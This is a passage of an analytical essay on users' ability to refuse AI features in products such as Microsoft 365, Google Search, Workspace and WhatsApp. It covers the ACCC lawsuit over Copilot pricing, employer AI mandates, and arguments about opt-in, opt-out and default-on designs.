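In Microsoft 365, unlike the other products, refusing the AI also involves money. Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025, when it expected the assistant to reach most of its 84 million consumer subscribers, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*. It raised prices at the same time, and in Australia the annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159.

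Subscribers who untick Copilot in each program still pay for it. To avoid the extra charge, they needed a "Classic" plan, which kept the old price and left out Copilot. Microsoft did not mention that plan in its emails to Australian subscribers. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued Microsoft over this in October 2025. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* describes what a typical subscriber saw. An email in January 2025 announced the AI features and the new price, and another arrived a week before renewal. The Classic plan appeared only after the subscriber opened the account settings, selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page.

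The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan and misled about 2.7 million people. If all of them had paid the higher price for a year, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in total, depending on how many had Family plans. Some would have chosen Copilot anyway, so any loss to subscribers must be smaller. The regulator learned about the plan partly from Reddit discussions and from customers who had found it while cancelling.

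Ten days after the ACCC filed its case, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers for not making the alternative clearer. It offered to refund the price difference to people who moved to Classic by the end of the year. It also said that Classic might not receive new features, so subscribers who refused the AI might also miss other improvements.

Microsoft is still defending itself in court. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes the company's main arguments. Microsoft contends that continual innovation is "the essence of a subscription software model", so adding Copilot was part of what subscribers were already buying. It calls Classic a "retention offer", a temporary and inferior plan meant to keep subscribers who were about to leave, and argues that it had no duty to advertise such an offer to everyone. It also points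 to a blog post and a support article from January 2025 that mentioned the plan. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary consumer. The court had not ruled when the firm wrote in July 2026.

New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint from the consumer organisation Consumer NZ about the same practice. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened a case on 26 June, partly because Microsoft appeared to have moved customers to the more expensive plan unless they acted to stop it. Microsoft promised to cooperate (Calatayud, *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*).

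Britain's CMA followed on 27 July. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that British subscribers pay £84.99 a year for Personal with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, which Microsoft has closed to new customers. According to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the regulator has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. All these cases concern what Microsoft told its customers, not whether a company may add AI to a subscription and charge more for it.

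### At work the administrator holds the switch

Google made a similar change to Workspace, the version of Gmail, Docs and its other office programs that many employers pay for. Until January 2025, companies paid extra for Gemini in these programs, typically $20 per employee per month. Google then included it in the standard business plans and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per employee per month. The change lowered the total bill for companies that had been buying Gemini separately and raised it for the others, which had not asked for the change.

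Employers buy the subscriptions to workplace software, and an administrator, usually in the IT department, decides which features each group of staff receives. The administrator can turn an AI assistant off for the whole company, even for employees who want it. The administrator can also leave it on and give staff no way to remove it, which is why people with work accounts may see no option to disable Copilot. Consumer Reports advises people with work computers to contact their administrator. A worker who objects therefore has to persuade a manager, which is harder than changing a setting and may draw unwelcome attention.

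Some employers go further and expect their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and would form part of their performance reviews. Later that year Meta told its employees that from 2026 it would assess them on what they achieved with AI. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools, and that regular use would count towards promotion. A worker at such a company who turned off every AI feature could get a worse review as a result. Log-ins are also a poor sign of enthusiasm, because people who know their employer is counting can open a tool and then ignore it.

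Surveys suggest that many workers avoid AI tools. WalkMe, a company owned by the business-software maker SAP, surveyed several thousand executives and employees for a 2026 report. Just over half of the workers had bypassed their employer's AI tools and done the work by hand at least once in the previous month, and about a third had not used AI at all. Some headlines gave the sum of these figures as the share of office workers refusing AI, 80 percent. That is an overstatement, because someone who did one task by hand may have used AI for ten others, and people who have never used AI may have no use for it in their jobs. WalkMe also sells software that helps companies get their staff to use new programs, so it benefits when employers worry about low use.

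In 2025 and 2026 surveys by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, about three in ten employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI plans. Writer counted refusing to use the tools as sabotage. The surveys are better evidence that avoidance is common than of how many workers object to AI on principle.

### Backlash, regulators and the scale of refusal

Most of the changes to the features themselves followed public criticism. Microsoft made Recall opt-in after security researchers and the press attacked it, although the British data protection regulator was also asking questions. It dropped Edge's history search and removed Copilot buttons from Windows after users complained. Apple suspended its news summaries under pressure from the BBC and other publishers. These concessions cost the companies fairly little, because none required them to lower a price or give up a large source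 of revenue.

Companies made the changes that involved money or competitors after regulators acted. Microsoft apologised and gave refunds in Australia after the ACCC sued it, and rival assistants regained free access to WhatsApp only under orders from competition authorities. No regulator in these cases has yet made a company add an off switch for users. The Meta AI button remains in WhatsApp despite both kinds of pressure, and users find it the hardest feature to avoid because leaving WhatsApp means persuading their friends to leave too.

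The table places each product on the scale of refusal, from the most control to the least.

| Product | How users could refuse the AI, by the latest 2026 reports | Place on the scale | What changed, and after what pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in Windows | Decline it during set-up | Asks first | Became opt-in after a backlash |
| Apple Intelligence | One toggle, on by default | Close to a master switch | News summaries suspended after publishers complained, then restored as opt-in |
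| Copilot answers in Bing | Install Microsoft's own extension | Switch for one feature | Extension added in June 2026, when Microsoft acknowledged that some users did not want AI |
| Samsung Galaxy AI | Separate switches, mostly on one page | Several settings | No retreat |
| Gemini on Android | Go back to Google Assistant | One setting, which will stop working when Google withdraws Assistant | Withdrawal of Assistant postponed |
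| Copilot in Windows | Uninstall the app | Scattered settings | Some buttons removed after a backlash |
| Edge | Separate settings; a switch for on-device AI in testing | Scattered settings | AI history search dropped after a backlash |
| Microsoft 365, home plans | Untick Copilot in each program; existing subscribers may be able to move to Classic to avoid the charge | Scattered settings, with a price attached | Apology and refunds in Australia after a lawsuit |
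| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Block it in individual chats; the button stays | Exit only | Access for rival assistants restored by regulators; no off switch |
| Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace at work | Ask the administrator | No individual refusal | No retreat on employees' control |

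## The view that people must be able to say no

The best-known defenders of a right to refuse AI features mostly don't mind if other people use them, and two of them run companies that build such features. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the chief executive of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, recalls telling interviewers before his appointment became public that the browser's AI features would be optional. He still faced a backlash, which he calls "a gut punch", and Mozilla rushed to release the switch that turns the features off. He now thinks that trust "starts with control" and that "the most important AI feature may be the ability to turn it off".

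Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, makes a similar case. "AI is everywhere. Did anyone give you a choice?" he asked in January 2026 in *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*, which launched a public vote on AI. According to DuckDuckGo's *Yes AI or No AI*, a staff interview, the vote had drawn over 85,000 responses by 21 January, about 93 percent of them against AI. But the voters were self-selected, and many found the link on Bluesky before the official launch. People also voted only for or against AI, which doesn't test Weinberg's claim that both groups want a choice.

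Weinberg is open about his commercial interest in this view. In *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, he describes the range of attitudes to AI as a market opportunity and compares DuckDuckGo to a restaurant that serves meat, vegetarian and vegan dishes. Enzor-DeMeo also sees user choice as Firefox's best selling point while other companies force AI on people. These commercial interests are a reason to be careful with their figures, but their arguments can still be good.

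EFF, the digital rights group, has no rival product to sell and is mainly concerned with private data. Sheila Morovati, who founded Habits of Waste, a small environmental non-profit in Los Angeles, objects to the energy that unwanted AI uses. Her campaign, Opt-In AI, asks companies to provide no AI until someone requests it. Supporters sign up and receive a ready-written email, which her team of four forwards to the technology companies. "If someone wants the AI tools, they have an On switch," she told Pogue, in *Rise Up, People! Make AI Optional!*

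### Three arguments for a right to refuse

These writers and campaigners rely on three different arguments, although none of them sets the arguments out step by step. The first is about autonomy:

1. People are entitled to decide how the tools they work and communicate with behave.
2. A company that substantially changes such a tool therefore needs its users' agreement.
3. Adding generative AI that appears or runs unasked is a substantial change.
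4. So companies need their users' agreement to add it, and users may refuse.

Mozilla's version of the first premise is "AI should work on your terms, not ours", from *Old habits die hard*, a post criticising Microsoft's promotion of Copilot. Accepting a product's terms of service is hardly informed agreement to an AI feature that did not exist at the time, though a company might argue that its users agreed. Dash (2025), in *The Internet of Consent*, points out that such terms, many of which he has written himself, generally let the company change them whenever it likes. Santa Clara University's *From Surprise and Delight to Startle and Dismay* adds that companies often put generative AI into familiar products without clearly explaining what it does.

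The second premise is the weakest. Companies move menus and redesign whole programs without asking, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. Much of this software is also a service that the company must run and update for everyone at once. Anyone who uses the autonomy argument must explain why an AI summary needs permission when a new toolbar does not.

The data argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns what a feature reads:

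1. Some AI features work by reading private material, such as emails, chats or images of the screen.
2. A company needs people's permission to use their private material for a new purpose.
3. Summarising messages, or training a model on them, is a new purpose.
4. So companies need permission for these uses, and people may refuse.

EFF applies this view to encrypted messaging, saying that users "must have an accessible way to disable AI access". It insists on an opt-out from training even though it concedes that AI tools generally become more accurate and useful as they train on more information.

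This argument covers fewer features than the autonomy argument. A Copilot button that nobody presses reads no data, and Google has to read a search query whether or not it shows an AI Overview. The third premise is also open to dispute. An email provider that already scans messages for spam could say that summaries serve the same purpose of helping people manage their mail. That defence is weaker for training, which mostly benefits the company and other users.

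The third argument is about dependence:

1. A company may impose a change on its users only if they can realistically refuse it or leave.
2. People cannot realistically leave some products, because their work, family life or access to public services depends on them.
3. So the makers of those products must let people refuse the change and stay.

The dependence argument is more favorable to companies than the autonomy argument, so it should persuade more people. It applies well to WhatsApp, but it gives little support for a right to refuse AI Overviews, perhaps the most resented AI feature, because searchers can easily use another search engine.

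The dependence argument also explains why competition may not be enough. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, expects companies to sell AI-free products much as streaming services sold ad-free viewing. That would help people who can pay or switch, but not people who are tied to a product.

### An off switch, or off until asked

People who accept these arguments still disagree about what companies owe their users. Enzor-DeMeo and Weinberg want an off switch. A DuckDuckGo employee recalls that Weinberg asks of every new feature, "where is the off switch?" DuckDuckGo uses "optional" to mean that users can turn its AI features off, not that the company asks first. Firefox users must likewise find the switch and turn it on themselves.

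Morovati considers an off switch the minimum. "I think the default has to change," she told Pogue, because studies show that opting out works less well than opting in. Her model is an earlier campaign against plastic cutlery in takeaway orders. Uber, Grubhub, Postmates and DoorDash eventually agreed to leave cutlery out unless the customer ticked a box. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knows what cutlery is for, but someone who has never seen an AI feature may not know whether to ask for it.

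Waste is another reason to keep AI off until someone asks for it. In *Please make AI opt-in*, Hidde points out that a button nobody presses uses little energy, while an automatic summary uses energy even if nobody reads it. An off switch would not prevent much of this waste if most people never touched it. But this argument is environmental and would weaken if AI used much less energy. A Google spokesman told Pogue that the cost of its AI features was falling. Pogue replied that a lower cost does not necessarily mean less electricity or pollution.

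Taken literally, the autonomy and data arguments support Morovati. If a company needs agreement before it makes a change, an off switch comes too late. Enzor-DeMeo's title says consent "is asked", but Firefox's switch only lets people object afterwards. The dependence argument requires only that people can refuse the feature and keep using the product.

The main argument for settling for an off switch is that if only a small minority refuses, asking everyone interrupts many people to protect a few. Enzor-DeMeo's figure of about 1 percent of Firefox users turning everything off might suggest that refusal is that rare.

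Some defenders would choose between opt-in and opt-out for each feature according to the stakes. EFF accepts an off switch for many AI features but wants opt-in consent before AI built into a device can read encrypted conversations. Weinberg similarly proposed in *What banning AI surveillance should look like, at a minimum* (September 2025) that many uses of AI for important decisions or sensitive data should be opt-in, and that people should at least be able to opt out of other AI profiling, meaning inferences about individual people.

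This is the most convincing version of the view, because a company can stop showing summaries as soon as a user objects but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from that user's messages. Opt-outs also work badly when companies hide them. A May 2026 study by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American digital rights group, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI did not clearly link to their data-sharing opt-out forms from their home pages or privacy policies (*AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers*, 2026).

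### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022, under President Biden, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy endorsed a limited right to refuse automated systems. The last of the five principles in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate". Under the Blueprint, whether this is appropriate depends on what people can reasonably expect in the circumstances, and on the need to keep services accessible and prevent serious harm.

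The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* recommends that organisations give people a short, clear notice that they can opt out, make opting out convenient, and not put them at a disadvantage for it. One of its examples is an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, so many people could not get benefits. The dependence argument is strongest in cases like this, because people cannot apply to a competitor for state benefits.

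The principle fits AI features in consumer software less well. The Blueprint covers only automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, and people who don't want an AI email summary already have a "human alternative", which is to read the email. The privacy principle is more relevant because it asks designers to seek permission before using people's data and to avoid defaults that invade privacy.

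The Blueprint was not government policy and created no enforceable rights, according to its own legal disclaimer. Its influence came through later documents. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued a memorandum requiring agencies to meet minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces these rules directly to the Blueprint, which Friedler helped to write.

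President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. A former White House adviser who had helped develop Biden's approach called this a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, the White House also removed the Blueprint, which had a profound influence on state and local laws, from its website. The Conference Board judged in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that the Blueprint was probably "no longer operative", though it had never had legal force.

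More of the 2024 memorandum survived. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, but Friedler and Selbst found that the replacement kept much of its structure, including the duty to stop using AI that fails the minimum safeguards. It also kept "meaningful opportunities for human intervention" in high-impact uses, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The right to opt out is narrower. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies that want to exempt a pilot programme from the safeguards to let people opt into and out of it "when possible". Both memoranda apply only to federal agencies, so neither gives anyone a way to refuse AI in Gmail or WhatsApp.

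### The spam-filter objection

One objection to a right to refuse AI features is that most people never agreed to have a spam filter, which is also a form of AI, as are the systems that recommend videos. In *There Is Only the Doing*, Minton told a friend who blocked accounts he suspected of using AI that the friend might as well stop looking at his phone. On this objection, if email summaries need permission, spam filters and autocorrect needed it too. Almost nobody thinks they did, so perhaps summaries don't need it either.

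Enzor-DeMeo replies that older machine learning mostly sorts and predicts, while generative AI creates new content, and he believes this difference is part of what divides people. Firefox users were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI than to turn off translation, which many found useful. The difference may explain why people dislike some features more than others, but it does not show that they have a right to refuse only those. The distinction is also unclear, because a translation is new text too, and Mozilla lists translation among its "AI-enhanced features".

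A better reply is that a right to refuse should depend on what a feature does, whatever technology it uses. The Blueprint took this approach, and both federal memoranda state that no system is "too simple" to count as AI. Nearly every email user wants spam filtered, and the filter usually puts the messages it catches in a folder where the user can check them. Autocorrect is more intrusive because it changes people's own words, but they can see the change as they type and can usually turn it off.

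A reader cannot tell whether an AI email summary is accurate without reading the original, which defeats much of the summary's purpose. People also disagree about whether they want AI at all. Weinberg combined several surveys and usage studies and estimated in June 2026 that about a third of Americans actively used AI chat tools, a third used them occasionally and a third never did. Chat tools are not the same as built-in features, but the split suggests that a company cannot safely assume a user wants summaries the way it can assume they want spam filtered.

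This reply does not justify a special rule for everything called generative AI. A translation tool that runs on the user's own computer, and only when the user asks, needs no more permission than a spam filter. A master switch that also blocks that tool goes further than the argument requires, although it is much easier to use than a list of exceptions. The reply also applies to some older features. Recommendation systems profile people and determine what they see, so anyone who accepts the reply should want people to be able to refuse those too, as Weinberg does for AI profiling.

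The reply may also weaken over time. If summaries become reliable and almost everyone wants them, they will be much like spam filters, and companies will have less reason to ask first. The objection to training on people's private messages would remain, because it does not depend on how many people like the result.

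## The view that switching AI on without asking is legitimate

Google's executives defend AI answers in Search mainly by saying that people want them. Liz Reid, who runs Search, says AI Overviews became possible once the models were fast and good enough for people to be "net better" off, according to PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on why search won't die when AI answers everything*. In April 2026, according to Search Engine Land, she called it a myth that people want either AI or the web and said they want both. She told Tech Brew that she could not foresee the links going away.

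Google's usage figures seem to support her view. Google reports billions of monthly users, and Reid said that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, according to Computing's *Google Search is no longer about searching*. That implies at least a sixteenfold rise in a year. The AI Mode figures are more persuasive because, as BGR's *Why Are People Ditching Google Search?* points out, people have to select AI Mode, whereas AI Overviews appear by default. In the American antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC*, federal judge Mehta (2025) found that Google searches in the United States had increased by 1.5 to 2 percent since AI Overviews arrived. Other causes may have contributed, but the figure shows no sign of users leaving in large numbers.

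Some defenders read too much into such numbers. Google gives searchers no setting to opt out of AI Overviews, yet in Search Engine Land's *Google just released an AI opt-out feature*, the search consultant Nick LeRoy writes that users aren't opting out of them. He also writes that AI gets users answers faster for a growing number of searches, and he may be right about that.

Even if most people are better off with AI answers, a company still has to justify not asking them and not letting the rest refuse.

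### Somebody has to pick the default

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in their 2008 book *Nudge* that whoever arranges a choice cannot avoid influencing it. A cafeteria has to put some dish at the front of the line, and people will take more of whatever is there. A software company is in the same position. Because people tend to keep default settings, an AI feature that ships switched off will mostly stay off, even for many people who would have liked it. Leaving it off is therefore not neutral, so the company might as well pick the setting it expects to suit most users.

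The argument from discovery is that people miss the benefits of features they have to find for themselves. In its ruling against Google, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) cited an internal Google study from 2018 in which over 35 percent of iPhone users did not know that they could download Google's search app. If so many people missed an app from such a well-known company, even more would probably miss an unfamiliar AI tool behind a settings menu. Somebody who struggles with long emails might never learn that the program could summarise them.

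In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein defend defaults that people can easily avoid, a condition that defenders of default-on AI tend to leave out. This condition is the "libertarian" part of the book's "libertarian paternalism". Apple Intelligence roughly meets it, since one toggle turns it off, but AI Overviews do not, because Google doesn't let users turn them off. *Nudge* is therefore a good defence only of default-on features that are easy to switch off.

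If the discovery argument is right that some people never open the settings to find a useful feature, those people will not open them to remove an annoying one either. The more a company relies on its users' inertia to justify turning AI on, the less it can infer from their leaving it on. Companies can also tell people about a feature without running it by asking once during set-up, as Microsoft does with Recall, though such questions add up if every new tool has its own.

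### Changing a product without a vote

Reid also argues, in an interview that Search Engine Roundtable summarised, that Search had changed a lot before AI Overviews. She said that Google takes the pace of change seriously, which is why it often uses opt-in trials and slow rollouts. PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on who will own search* cites a tracker that lists 173 updates to Google's algorithms and AI search between 2000 and 2026, including the addition of BERT, a language model, in 2019. Google did not ask searchers to approve these changes, and few would have wanted to be asked. Microsoft appeals to the same custom of changing products without asking in its Australian court case, where it argues that continual innovation is the essence of a subscription.

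PPC Land concedes that the current changes are more visible to users than the earlier ones. The older updates mostly affected which links appeared and in what order, while an AI Overview puts text written by Google's own software above the links. This visibility doesn't clearly count against Google, because searchers can see an AI Overview and complain about it, whereas a change in ranking may steer them without their noticing. The custom is good evidence that companies may change products without asking first, but weaker evidence that they may withhold an off switch, since software companies have also long let people turn features off.

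One argument against an off switch is that each optional feature creates another version of the product that the company has to test, repair and explain. Google has used this argument against publishers who wanted to keep their pages out of AI answers. PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge* reports that in February 2026 Sulina Connal, who manages Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, called such a control a "huge engineering project". She explained that AI is "integral to how search works", according to Search Engine Roundtable.

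Offering a second version of search without AI Overviews might also slow improvement. The court found that Google uses data about its users' behaviour to improve every stage of the search process. If people never see AI Overviews, Google cannot learn from what they click or ignore which summaries are bad. If the most critical users all opted out, Google might learn about errors more slowly.

But Google began testing the publishers' control less than four months after Connal spoke. A switch for searchers should also be easier to build, because Google would only have to stop showing the summary, not keep particular websites out of it. Mozilla and DuckDuckGo are tiny compared with Google, and both maintain off switches. Their AI features are simpler, so the comparison isn't exact, but cost is a better excuse for a small developer than for a company as rich as Google.

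### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives the most general defence of launching first. He champions "permissionless innovation", the idea that innovators should not need approval before they create something. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which in R Street's *Weekend Interview* he calls the "mother, may I" approach. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that if precaution prevails, people will have fewer services, lower-quality goods, higher prices and a declining standard of living.

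Applied to AI, his position is that companies should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* contrasts this with the broad AI laws that American states have been passing. The approach is attractive because nobody knows in advance which AI features will be useful, and a regulator who had to approve each one would probably block some good ones. Companies would also learn less, because they find out what people want partly by releasing features.

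Thierer, however, objects to requiring permission from public officials. A company can release an AI feature without a regulator's approval and still ask its users, or let them turn it off, as Firefox did with its master switch. His argument therefore counts against a law requiring opt-in consent for every AI feature, but has little bearing on whether a company ought to offer a choice voluntarily. It is also compatible with lawsuits like the Australian one against Microsoft, since he would leave specific abuses, such as misleading customers about a price, to targeted law.

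### Can dissatisfied users leave?

Permissionless innovation relies on people being able to reject what they dislike. Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, says they can, writing in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026) that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". Dan Greenberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*, similarly attributes Google's success to its offering "something people like".

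Users' ability to leave might justify turning AI on by default, because it gives each unhappy user a remedy and because the threat of losing users might stop a company from making changes that people hate. Google Search users do have this remedy, since changing search engines takes a minute and they have no contacts or files to move. The Next Web's *Google's AI search overhaul is great for Google and bad for everyone* lists several alternatives that let people turn AI off. One of these, Startpage, passes searches to Google without identifying the searcher and returns Google's results, so people can avoid the AI answers and still get Google's links.

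The threat is much weaker, for reasons found in the court's August 2024 ruling. The court held that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search, partly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make Google the default. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by those contracts. Another 20 percent went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded, where Google is also the default.

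People can change these settings but seldom do. In a 2015 Google study, 12 of 26 iPhone users did not notice when researchers secretly switched their search engine from Google to Bing. Participants could easily switch back but felt no great urgency to. In 2020 Google projected that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple replaced it as the default. Apparently most people kept the default mainly because they didn't care enough to switch, not because switching was hard.

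Google can fairly point to Windows computers, where about 80 percent of searches go to Google even though Microsoft makes Bing the default. Most of those searches now go through Chrome, which people had to download, but Google's share was already that high when Chrome launched. So many people will abandon a default when they strongly prefer something else. The court accepted this and attributed it to Google's quality and famous name. But someone leaving Google over AI Overviews has to switch from the best-known search engine to one they may never have heard of.

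Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes the finding that most weakens the argument from competition. Google admitted that it made product changes without worrying that users might leave, and the court treated this as a sign of monopoly power. An internal study also found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. If so, the fact that few people left after AI Overviews arrived is weak evidence that they approved. However, the court was not judging AI Overviews and did not find that Google's users were captive. In 2025 Mehta repeated that Google has the industry's best search engine.

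Competition has also changed since the trial. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that technology has revived competition where antitrust law could not. Mehta agreed that chatbots such as ChatGPT might be "game changers", and an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. But these companies are competing mostly over who has the best AI. That may give Google a strong reason to improve its AI answers and little reason to offer searchers a version without them. People who want less AI are relying on small companies.

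### What the court ordered, and what happens next

Mehta chose mostly to help Google's competitors and business partners rather than make it easier for ordinary users to leave. In September 2025 he let Google keep Chrome and continue paying to be the default. He also refused to require choice screens, which ask people which search engine they want, because he thought courts should avoid designing products and nobody had shown that the screens increased competition.

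The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, filed on 5 December 2025, limits Google's default deals to one year. It bars Google from making access to its Play Store conditional on a phone maker installing Search, Chrome or Google's generative AI products. If Google supplies several of its apps in one package, phone makers must be able to disable those they decline to license, but the judgment gives phone owners no such right.

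Searchers could still benefit indirectly. For five years, Google must sell its ranked web results to qualifying rivals, which may display them however they like. In principle, a rival could use them to build a better search engine without AI answers. But the judgment lets a rival use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its American searches in the first year, and the cap then falls, so the rival would have to develop its own technology.

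Google asked the court to pause these measures, among others, when it appealed in January 2026, arguing that they would endanger Americans' privacy and discourage rivals from building their own products. The Justice Department and the states also appealed. According to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), they want the lower court to reconsider a ban on payments for defaults, and warn that "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its monopoly profits against AI rivals. Google wants the whole verdict reversed. It argues, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law.

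Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The finding that Google broke the law still stands, but the court could overturn it or order tougher remedies. Even the current remedies are being carried out slowly. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), the two sides were still negotiating in late July over whether staff of the committee that helps enforce the judgment could be forced to testify.

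### Where the defence works

The case for switching AI on without asking is most convincing when a feature does nothing until someone uses it and the product is easy to leave. Google's AI Mode is a good example. According to Notebookcheck, a Google spokesperson told a journalist that "people have to choose to navigate to AI Mode". A searcher who ignores the tab loses only a little screen space, so asking permission to add it would be excessive.

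AI Overviews are harder to defend because they appear whether or not users want them, although unhappy users can easily switch to another search engine. The same applies to the search box that Google introduced in May 2026. TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* noted that users cannot decline it, and NPR's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) reported that it would be the same for everyone. Being able to leave makes this tolerable, but it doesn't explain why Google could not also offer a setting to turn these features off.

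Meta can reasonably say that an unused Meta AI button in WhatsApp does little harm, but not that people who dislike it can easily leave. The claim that unused features do little harm is weaker for Microsoft 365, because subscribers can pay for Copilot without ever using it.

The defence is weakest for automatic AI in products that people cannot leave, such as email summaries that an employer's administrator has left on. The summaries may still be useful, and the employer may have good reasons to want them. But the employee can't switch to a competing product, and the argument that every default must be easy to avoid counts against the company.

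## The view that personal opt-outs are not enough

In December 2025, after Mozilla promised a switch that would turn off all of Firefox's AI features, Hidde de Vries explained on his blog why this would not satisfy him. De Vries, who used to work at Mozilla, welcomed the switch and found several features sensible, such as page translation and automatic image descriptions. He already used a version of Firefox without AI, so he had little to turn off. But he listed others who could suffer from AI whatever he did with his own browser, including citizens pushed towards extremism by biased summaries, students who never learn to take in long texts, people who get dangerous advice from a chatbot, and hospitals that compete with data centres for electricity.

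The list mixes two kinds of harm. The student and the person with the chatbot use AI themselves, so opting out could in principle protect them, but a hospital patient in a power shortage can't be protected that way. Hidde doesn't estimate how large any of these harms are, and Firefox can add only a little to most of them, partly because some of its AI runs on the user's own computer. Still, he is right that a personal switch cannot help someone whose complaint is about other people's AI. He therefore asks Mozilla for opt-in features and for things no personal setting could provide, such as safeguards against indirect harm.

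### One email and two sets of settings

Suppose Nadia, a nurse, turns off every AI feature in her email account. She writes a long message to Paul, who arranges the shifts at her clinic. She offers to work nights in March if somebody covers her Thursdays, when she takes her mother to chemotherapy. Paul's email program summarises long messages by default. The summary reads "Nadia can work nights in March", and Paul, who is in a hurry, fills in the rota from that.

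Nadia's opt-out kept summaries out of her own inbox, as intended. But Paul's software still processed her message, including the part about her mother's illness, and Paul acted on a summary sentence that she neither wrote nor saw. She could ask him to turn the summaries off, but she would have to ask everyone else she writes to as well, and Paul may like them. If he does, no combination of settings will satisfy them both.

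The summary came from a default that neither Paul nor Nadia chose. Senders have never controlled what happens to their letters, and Paul could have skimmed the message and made the same mistake himself, or forwarded it to a colleague, but he would have known he was doing so. Nadia would also object to software reading about her mother even if the summary were perfectly accurate.

Google faced a similar complaint long before AI summaries, over software that scanned Gmail messages, including those from people without Gmail accounts, to target advertising. Google argued that everyone who uses email implicitly accepts such processing. In 2013 a federal court in California rejected this argument because accepting it "would eviscerate the rule against interception", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reported. But in 2014 the judge decided that the plaintiffs could not sue as a group,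 because the court would have to examine each person's consent separately, and the individual plaintiffs settled.

Daniel Matera, who had never had a Gmail account, sued Google in 2015 on behalf of non-users alone. In *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California again refused to treat the scanning as part of the "ordinary course" of running an email service. The parties first agreed that Google would stop scanning emails for advertising before delivery but would continue scanning them on its servers (EPIC, *Google Settles Wiretapping Suit, Shifts Scanning of Gmail Messages to Servers*, 2016). In February 2018, more than seven years after the first lawsuit, the judge approved a settlement in which Google agreed to stop scanning emails sent to Gmail users (Mealey's, *Google Email-Scanning Class Action Settlement Receives Final Approval*,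 2018). Nadia would probably have a weaker case than Matera, because a summary that helps the recipient looks more like part of an email service than advertising does.

De Brouwer (2020), in *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities*, identifies the common problem in these cases as an externality, a harm that a transaction imposes on someone outside it, as when a factory pollutes a stream. People who upload photographs of friends, or send off a DNA test that reveals their relatives' genes, get a service partly in exchange for other people's data, and their consent pre-empts the consent of those people. In the email example, Nadia's mother is in the weakest position, since she neither sent nor received the message. De Brouwer wants companies to bear the burden, through products that protect outsiders by design and through shared legal responsibility for the data.

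Other harms to non-users are far worse than a muddled rota. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, cites evidence about AI that creates sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about systems that scan people's faces in public without their consent. A woman shown in a deepfake is harmed by someone else's choice to use AI, and changing the settings on her own phone will not remove the image.

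### Why individual choices can add up badly

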